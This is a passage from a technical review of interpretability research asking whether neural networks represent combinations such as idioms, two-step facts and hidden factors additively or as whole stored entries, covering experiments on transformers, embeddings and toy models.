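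Averaging each word's tokens near the start of Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy by 25.0 percentage points. The drop was 5.9 points a quarter of the way through the model and 1.8 points at the end. In Gemma 2B, the drop was instead larger later on, at 16.2 points a quarter of the way through and 31.0 points at three quarters. Words evidently don't become units at the same depth across models.

Keeping only the last token's vector was usually worse. At a quarter of the model's depth, it lowered accuracy by 17.9 points in Qwen 3B and 94.6 points in Llama 3 8B. The Llama result seems hard to reconcile with the finding that an athlete's sport was readable from the last token of the name. But Aljaafari and colleagues accept that the last token may work for some names and numbers, and a readable fact is only a small part of what a model needs from a text. Merging tokens also shortens the sequence, which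 might itself disrupt the model. A loss of accuracy shows that the tokens aren't interchangeable with their merged vector, but it is compatible with both a lookup table and composition.

### Idioms and noun compounds

Idioms are natural candidates for a lookup table because their meanings are conventional. Neither word in "hot potato" alone suggests an awkward problem that nobody wants to handle. A model could still represent an idiom by composition and get its meaning wrong, or add a correction to the vectors for its words.

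Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜀-compositionality*, studied models that turn a whole text into one vector, often for use in search. They started from a principle in the study of meaning: if two words mean the same, exchanging them shouldn't change the meaning of the sentence. Perfect synonyms are rare, so they compared distances instead. For two words *a* and *b* in a sentence *c*,

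ε = (distance between the sentence with *a* and the sentence with *b*) / (distance between *a* and *b*) − 1.

Suppose "black" and "dark" are 0.4 apart, and replacing "black box" with "dark box" moves a sentence's vector by 0.1. Then ε is 0.1/0.4 − 1 = −0.75. Most of a sentence stays the same when one word changes, so ε would usually be negative even for an idiom. Wold and colleagues therefore compared ε with a baseline from the same sentence, such as the value for replacing "dark box" with "dim box". If the baseline is −0.85, changing the original phrase has a larger effect than changing one substitute for another.

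They did this for 275 English noun compounds in 825 sentences. People had classed the compounds as compositional ("winter solstice"), partly compositional ("face value") or non-compositional ("hot potato"). The table shows how strongly ε tended to exceed its baseline, with 50% meaning no tendency either way:

| Model | Compositional | Partly compositional | Non-compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 42.0% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
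| UAE | 44.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3 embedding | 62.2% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3, averaged tokens | 80.8% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| Sentence-BERT | 34.6% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| ModernBERT, averaged tokens | 46.7% | 47.2% | 44.4% |

E5 and UAE match the human classes most closely. Qwen3 and DeBERTa treat even the compositional compounds as special. Wold and colleagues suggest this may come from overfitting to frequent phrases. ModernBERT barely distinguishes between the classes.

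Frequency is the main alternative explanation. "Black box" is much more common than "dark box" or "dim box", so a model might treat it differently because it is familiar rather than because it is an idiom. The increase from the first column to the last is better evidence than any one figure, because familiar phrases appear in all three classes, but the comparison doesn't control for differences in frequency between the classes. Some substitutes are also poor, such as "an sour test" for "an acid test", and the data set counts "apple" and "pear" as synonyms.

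The evidence here is purely geometric and covers only the size of a change. In an additive code, replacing "black" with "dark" should move the vector by the same distance and in the same direction in every phrase. Distance alone can't test this, because two steps of equal length may point in unrelated directions. It also can't distinguish a separate vector for "black box" from a composed vector with a correction.

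A better test would fit an additive rule to literal compounds that share words with the idioms, such as "black coat" and "cardboard box", and use it to predict "black box". Larger residuals for idioms than for equally frequent literal phrases would be evidence that the model stores idioms as whole entries. If the difference disappeared after matching for frequency, the present results would be weak evidence about idioms.

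An idiom can also have its own entry and still keep its parts. Wold and colleagues point out that people can understand "it's raining tigers and wolves" as an exaggerated version of "it's raining cats and dogs". A model that stored the original phrase as an indivisible unit would have trouble with the variation.

### Two-step questions answered in one

A function and its argument also form a pair. To find the birth year of a film's director, a model could first find the director and then the year, or go directly from the film to the year. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested Llama 3 3B on such questions. The model was given ten inputs with their answers and then a new input, without a description of either step.

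Depending on the task, the model got the final answer wrong on 20 to 100% of the examples for which it could do every step. This failure rate fell with model size, from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in a comparison across four tasks. Such failures could come from a table that lacks some entries or from composition that breaks down partway through, so the researchers examined the activations.

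They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to activations from earlier layers. If the director's name ranks near the top before the birth year does, the model has probably computed the name on the way to the year. For each example, they took the highest reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, and so on. They looked only at questions where the model got the steps and the final answer right.

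Of the examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. When the model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym usually appeared first, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. The model was only slightly more accurate on tasks with more visible intermediate answers (*r*² = 0.22), so it can apparently succeed whether or not the intermediate answer is visible.

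The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer because it detects only information stored in the directions the model uses to choose words, and the researchers looked only for the first token of each name. A second decoding method gave similar results. They also copied activations between related tasks, for example from a question about the German translation of one word's antonym to a question about the Spanish translation of another's. This raised the score of the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym, which shows that the visible intermediate answer affects the output there. The effects were smaller for questions without a visible intermediate answer, but the researchers inserted the activations at one typical location, which might not be where the model would use an intermediate answer to those questions.

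Even if the model skips the director, it may not have a separate entry for every film. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one vector per task that, when added to the input's vector, should give the answer's vector:

film + (film to director's birth year) ≈ birth year.

The better the formula worked for a task, the less visible the intermediate answer was (*r*² = 0.65, and 0.66 on average across all five models tested). The formula is an additive code for functions and arguments. The model would treat "birth year of the director" as a single unit and add it to a reusable vector for the film. It would thus store the pair of functions as a whole, but not every pair of a function and an argument.

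The good fit may have a simpler explanation. The researchers scored it by cosine similarity, without requiring the right answer to be the closest. Vectors for different years are probably similar to one another, so a sum that points toward years in general could score well without identifying the right one. Testing whether the additive code is sufficient would require putting the predicted vector into the model and checking whether the model gives the director's actual birth year.

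A model can also use direct and two-step paths together. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer even though a shortcut exists.

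The evidence for the shortcut is less secure. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy network with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. A direct link from Dallas to Austin could therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model.

Both kinds of seemingly direct answer could turn out to be composed. This would be the case if researchers found the director's identity in a direction that the logit lens misses, and replacing it with another director's identity changed the model's answer to that director's birth year.

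## When training produces each code

Trained networks build some pair vectors from components and appear to store others whole. The data, the task, and the network's size and depth affect which code training produces. Most of the evidence comes from small networks because researchers can choose their training data and calculate in advance what each code would look like.

### Independence of the factors

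In a hypothetical example, a machine prints one object after another, each in one of two colours and one of two shapes. One hidden process picks the colours and another picks the shapes, and each has an internal state that changes over time. A network receives only an arbitrary token number for each object, such as 3 for a red square, and must predict the next token. To predict well, it has to estimate the current state of both processes.

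In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data of this kind and compared two ways to represent the estimate. Suppose the colour process can be in state A or B and the shape process in state C or D. The *joint representation* has a probability for each of the four combinations, and because these add up to 1, they vary in three dimensions. The *factored representation* has one probability for A and one for C, which takes two dimensions. With four states per process, the joint representation would take 15 dimensions and the factored one 6, the same limits as for a lookup table and an additive code on the 4×4 grid.

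The factored representation is an additive code, since it adds a vector for the colour process to a vector for the shape process. The joint representation is a tensor product when the two estimates are independent, because each entry is then a colour probability times a shape probability. If the network also assigns probability 1 to one colour state and one shape state, one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, as in a lookup table with one neuron per pair.

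The factored representation loses nothing if the two estimates stay independent after every token. Say that all four combinations are equally likely at first. A red square then appears, and red is four times as likely in state A as in B (0.8 against 0.2), while square is four times as likely in C as in D. The probabilities become

AC 0.64, AD 0.16, BC 0.16, BD 0.04.

Two numbers, 0.8 for A and 0.8 for C, are enough to recover all four pair probabilities by multiplication. When the next token arrives, each pair probability is multiplied by one factor for the colour process and one for the shape process, so it is still a colour term times a shape term.

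Now suppose a fault replaces half of the tokens with one of the four chosen at random. After a red square, the probabilities are 0.445, 0.205, 0.205 and 0.145. A and C each have a probability of 0.65, so if they were independent, their joint probability would be 0.42 rather than 0.445. They are correlated because a genuine token is evidence for both A and C, while a random one is evidence for neither. The factored representation cannot encode this correlation.

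Shai and colleagues call processes *conditionally independent* if, for each token *x*, the matrix that updates the joint probabilities is a tensor product of one matrix per process:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ …

The processes may still influence each other. For instance, each printed colour could change how the shape process moves to its next state. The token reveals the colour, so the network can identify which change occurred and update the two estimates separately.

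### Five hidden processes

In the main experiment, five independent processes each contributed one part to every token. Three of the parts had three possible values and two had four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The estimate for one process varies in two dimensions, so the factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

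At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The number fell below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11. A full joint representation has 242 dimensions, but some vary so little that about 135 would account for 95% of the variance. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but models with up to 480 dimensions also learned factored representations.

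A low dimension alone doesn't prove that a code is additive, so Shai and colleagues also fitted linear readouts, which accurately recovered the estimates for all five processes. They then varied one process at a time, which gave five sets of activations. The dimensions of the five sets added up to 14, and together the sets spanned 12, so the processes used nearly separate parts of the space.

The factoring begins in the table of stored token vectors, before the network calculates anything. The 432 vectors occupied only about 12 dimensions, and an additive code for these tokens needs exactly 12, with two for each three-valued part and three for each four-valued part.

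The processes didn't have to be independent in the ordinary sense. The activations also settled at 10 dimensions on a second data set, where each process depended on the outputs of the earlier ones in a chain but the processes remained conditionally independent. Other architectures factored less sharply. In a small recurrent network with 32 dimensions, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, but in one with 64, it took about 16.

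The 95% threshold leaves room for a small interaction residual, and the months task in the section on tests showed that later layers can depend on a residual. The experiment therefore shows that the code is mostly additive, but it does not rule out that the network also uses a non-additive part.

Shai and colleagues then added noise by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens at random. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later. Noise of up to 5% made little difference to the final result. At 10% and above, the network used more dimensions, but even at 50% its activations were closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

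They conclude that transformers have a bias toward factoring, even when it makes predictions worse. A simpler account is that the separate estimates supply most of the useful information in this data, and gradual training picks up the most useful information first. The two accounts would differ on data where the separate estimates are useless and only their combination predicts the next token. A network biased toward factoring itself should still factor at first, but the simpler account gives no reason to expect this.

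### Tasks that depend on the combination

Next-token prediction suits an additive code when the factors are independent. Adding scores multiplies probabilities, as with the captions in Trager and colleagues' analysis, so the best score for "red square" is then a score for red plus a score for square. A linear readout can compute this sum from an additive code.

Other tasks depend on the particular combination, such as picking out only black circles and white triangles. By the diagonal argument, no linear readout of an additive code can do this, so training must produce an interaction residual somewhere before the output. One extra direction is enough for this task on a 2×2 grid, so training needn't produce a whole lookup table, and the earlier layers can stay additive.

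If only a network's readout is trained, its output for an unseen pair can only be the sum of a colour value and a shape value. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove this for *kernel models* in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization*. A kernel model has a learned weight for each training input. Its output for a new input is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the similarity between that training input and the new one. A network with fixed inner layers and a trained readout is a kernel model in which the similarity between two inputs is the inner product of their activation vectors.

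They assume that the similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. On the grid, it is *k*₂ for two identical pairs, *k*₁ for two pairs that share a colour or a shape, and *k*₀ for two pairs that share neither. If yellow star is missing from the training data, the output for it is

*k*₀ × (the sum of all weights)
+ (*k*₁ − *k*₀) × (the sum of the weights of yellow objects)
+ (*k*₁ − *k*₀) × (the sum of the weights of stars).

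The first line is the same for every input, the second depends only on the colour, and the third depends only on the shape. A pair from the training data has one more term, its own weight times *k*₂ − 2*k*₁ + *k*₀. If this factor is above zero, the term lets the model learn any exception in the training data. Yellow star is not in the training data, so it has no weight of its own and lacks this term.

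Such a model can memorise the answers to a task but may not be able to extend them. If it is learning which items belong to the same group and is trained on the facts that A matches B and B matches C, it still can't infer that A matches C, because "same group" is an exclusive-or on a larger grid. It can, however, learn an ordering in which A beats B and B beats C, because each item can have a score.

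When inputs have three components, storing pairs can help a model generalise. Suppose each input has a colour, a shape and a signal indicating whether to sort by colour or by shape, with colours and shapes each divided into two classes. If the training data includes every signal–colour pair and every signal–shape pair, the model can store a value for each. Adding the two values that apply to an input gives the right class, even if its colour and shape never occurred together in training.

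Whether the model finds this solution depends on what the training data leaves out. In the hardest version of the task, the training data contained no objects with a colour from the second class and a shape from the first. A model could then get two thirds of the training examples right by answering "first class" whenever the signal meant colour and "second class" whenever it meant shape, but this rule is wrong for every missing object. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all did worse than chance on the missing objects. They did better than chance when the data left out fewer combinations.

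The theory assumes that the inner layers stay fixed, so it best describes ordinary networks whose inner layers change little in training, which happens when they are very wide or start with large weights. Even so, a sum of values for components and familiar combinations closely predicted the outputs of the fully trained image networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested this only on tasks that such sums can solve.

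### How many pairs occur, and how often

Reusing components speeds up learning when there are many pairs. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, and every pair equally common, a red square appears on average once in 10,000 examples and something red appears once in 100. Training therefore adjusts a vector for "red" 100 times as often as one for "red square".

This advantage disappears if the data contains only red squares, green circles, blue triangles and yellow stars, so that each colour occurs with only one shape. Training would then adjust a colour vector exactly as often as a pair vector. If a few pairs are very common, each can also have enough examples to get its own entry. This argument relies only on counting. The experiments below vary how many pairs occur or how often training repeats them all, but none makes some pairs common and others rare.

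Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separately varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations in the training data. They found that image models generalised to new combinations because the training data was more diverse, not merely because there was more of it. As the models saw more combinations, their representations became more additive.

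Coverage also affects how much a model relies on memorised pairs when the task is perfectly additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a task in which every component has a number and the answer is the sum of the two numbers. Let

*s* = (*k*₁ − *k*₀)/(*k*₂ − *k*₀).

The value of *s* is 1/2 for an additive code and 0 for a code with one neuron per pair. The remainder, 1 − 2*s*, is the share of the similarity specific to the pair.

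Suppose the training data contains every pair in which at least one component has one of *p* chosen values. If these values average zero, and so do the values of all components, the model's answer for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

*m* = *ps*/(1 + (*p* − 2)*s*).

With *s* = 0.4 and *p* = 1, *m* is two thirds, so the model answers 2.67 for 3 + 1. During training, the model splits each answer between the weights for the components and the weight for the pair, because this keeps the weights small overall. The weight for a new pair is untrained and contributes nothing, so the answer is too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this problem a *memorisation leak*. With *p* = 3, *m* rises to 0.86.

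They found the same pattern in image networks trained to add values assigned to pictures, such as two handwritten digits side by side. The answers for new pairs were too close to zero, and larger training sets reduced the problem. Moving the digits closer together made a convolutional network's code more specific to the pair and pushed its answers for new pairs even closer to zero. Such a network processes an image in small patches, so a patch is more likely to contain parts of both digits when they are close.

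### Memorising first or generalising first

Modular addition is the best-known example of a network moving from memorised answers to a structured code. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on part of the table for operations such as addition modulo 97. The networks soon answered the training examples perfectly, but they did poorly on the rest of the table until they had trained for much longer. The researchers called this delayed improvement *grokking*. The delay was longer when the training data covered less of the table.

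Later researchers analysed a network that had learned modular addition and found the circle method described in the section on whole-pair codes. The circles had formed gradually, while the network still failed on new sums. The usual explanation is that *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, slowly favours the circle method because it answers every sum with smaller weights than memorisation needs.

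The order can also be reversed. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an invented language in which any of 50 words in category M can precede any of 50 words in category N, and likewise for categories P and Q. Each of the 5,000 possible word pairs occurred exactly once in the data, and the researchers withheld about a fifth of them from training. The networks could therefore see every word in many pairs without seeing the withheld pairs.

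A four-layer transformer with 32 dimensions learned the rule almost perfectly within about 1,000 training steps. After an M word, it gave nearly all its probability to N words, even in the sentences with withheld pairs. This probability began to fall much later in training, and it fell further in a network with 128 dimensions.

To examine the word vectors, Wang and colleagues inserted artificial vectors between the centres of categories M and P. After a few hundred steps, the networks treated vectors near the M centre like M words and vectors near the P centre like P words, with a smooth change between them. By the end of training, the 128-dimensional network still made useful predictions for many real words, but no longer did so for the space between them. It gave N words a low probability even after a vector at the exact centre of M.

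Repetition may be the main reason. Each training step used 64 of the 8,000 training sentences, so each pair had appeared about eight times after 1,000 steps and about 4,000 times by the end of training, at 500,000 steps. More training also changes other things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

The word categories are probably also much easier to discover than a circle for modular addition, which would explain why generalisation came first here. Wang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, so no penalty pushed the networks away from memorisation later. They argue that their results count against the view that language models start to generalise only once they run out of capacity to memorise. But they measured predictions and word vectors, not pair vectors, so we can't tell where the networks stored the memorised pairs.

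### Why analogies appear in word embeddings

For word embeddings, theory predicts the additive code from the statistics of the data. Models such as word2vec give each word a vector based on which other words appear near it in a large body of text. These vectors roughly satisfy king − man + woman = queen, which is the parallelogram rule for a grid of royalty and sex. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves this relation with explicit error terms.

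Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, start from the assumption that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute affects the word's context independently. For two words, let M be the number of times they occur together divided by the number expected by chance. In this model, M is a product with one factor per attribute. Suppose that sharing an attribute multiplies M by 1.5 and differing in it multiplies M by 0.5. For the two attributes of royalty and sex, this gives

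| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **queen** | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **man** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| **woman** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

If we treat each row as the word's vector, king − man + woman is (1.75, 1.25, −0.75, 1.75), which differs from the vector for queen by 1 in every entry. Taking logarithms first turns the products into sums, so each difference in an attribute lowers the entry by the same amount, about 1.1, and the analogy holds exactly. The additive code comes from independence, as it did for the hidden processes.

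Embeddings usually keep only the strongest directions in such a table, which helps the analogy hold even without logarithms. The four directions in the table above have strengths of 4 for the overall average, 2 for royalty, 2 for sex and 1 for the interaction (the product of royalty and sex). Vectors built from the first three satisfy the analogy exactly, and adding the interaction breaks it.

The interaction between two attributes is weaker than either of them, but it can be stronger than a third attribute. If three attributes have relative strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the interaction between the first two has a strength of 0.81, so it enters the embedding before the third attribute. Korchinski and colleagues use this to explain why embeddings built from raw ratios can solve fewer analogies as dimensions are added. Embeddings built from Wikipedia text did better on a standard set of 19,544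 analogies when they used logarithms instead of raw ratios.

The theory requires many more words than attributes, so that each attribute appears in many different combinations, but not every combination has to exist as a word. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise, and analogies still worked very well.

It also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies survive when researchers delete every co-occurrence of paired words such as "king" and "queen". Eight binary attributes give 256 words and a co-occurrence table with 65,536 entries. Deleting the entries for words that differ only in sex removes 256 of them, or 0.4%. The vector for "queen" barely changes because it also depends on all the other words that occur near "queen".

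Korchinski and colleagues' model simplifies real words. They point out that a word such as "bank" has several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies. The model also leaves out combinations that have a context of their own, such as the "green house" example from Trager and colleagues.

### Capacity and depth

A shortage of dimensions can't be the only reason that networks learn compositional codes. Superposition can pack a large table into few dimensions, and the transformers with 480 dimensions had enough room for the joint representation but still learned a factored one.

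Extra capacity makes it easier to memorise pairs later in training. Wang and colleagues tested this in a second invented language with 100,000 possible five-word strings, half of which they used for training. Three transformers of increasing size all learned the general pattern first, giving withheld strings about the same probability as training strings. The smallest, with one layer and eight dimensions, still did roughly this after a million training steps. By the end, the medium-sized network gave a typical withheld string a lower probability than about 88% of the training strings, and the largest gave it a lower probability than close to 100% of them.

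The largest network had both more layers and more dimensions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory isolates depth, but only for networks with random weights. They prove that as the number of ReLU layers grows without limit, the similarity between inputs comes to depend only on whether their full combinations match. Such a network is effectively a lookup table, even if its input has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape.

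A standard formula for very wide random ReLU layers without biases shows how quickly this happens. The last column uses the addition task above with *p* = 1.

| Random layers | Share of similarity specific to the pair | Answer for a new pair, as a share of the correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 74% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 51% |

Each layer contains neurons that respond to combinations of their inputs, so in an untrained network, added depth favours a lookup table. Training can reverse this effect. The four-layer transformers that Shai and colleagues studied had an additive code at the output of their last layer. We should therefore expect depth to favour lookup tables mainly when the inner layers change little during training.

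### Why compositional vectors may not generalise

Many networks have compositional vectors but still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues describe an example from Kim and Linzen (2020), who trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, the network often made mistakes when "hedgehog" was the object. A network that builds "hedgehog as object" from a word vector and a role vector should interpret such sentences correctly.

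McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations they have encountered. They illustrate this with a thought experiment about word2vec, which stores a separate vector for each word. Nothing in its design makes related words have related vectors, so any regularity must come from training. If "queen" never appeared in the training text, training would never adjust its vector. Even if the vectors for "king", "man" and "woman" were perfectly regular, king − man + woman would not lead to the stored vector for "queen".

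Deleting "queen" entirely is much more drastic than deleting only its links with "king". Without those links, "queen" still occurs near thousands of other words, and those co-occurrences place it correctly. Leaving one of the 432 tokens out of Shai and colleagues' data would be like deleting "queen" entirely, because nothing in training would move that token's stored vector to the right place.

The thought experiment also shows why withholding pairs from a fit tests something different from withholding them from training. McCoy and colleagues withheld word-position pairs only from their fits, so their results couldn't show whether a network would apply its rule to a pair left out of training.

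The explanation fits stored vectors best. A transformer that computes "hedgehog as object" by multiplying the "hedgehog" vector by a slot matrix would get a sensible result the first time, provided the matrix works for all nouns. McCoy and colleagues present their suggestion only as a possibility and leave open whether it applies to networks more complex than a lookup table.

The memorisation leak is another possible explanation. The readout relies partly on directions specific to familiar pairs, so it can give the wrong answer even when the vector for the new pair is exactly where the rule predicts. Shortcuts in the training data can have the same effect.

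We could tell these explanations apart by leaving certain pairs out of training and then recording the network's vectors for them. Component vectors fitted to the training pairs would predict the vectors for the omitted pairs. If the network's own vectors were far from these predictions, and replacing them with the predicted vectors corrected its answers, the error would come from how the network builds pairs. If its vectors matched the predictions but its answers were still wrong, the error would come from the later layers.
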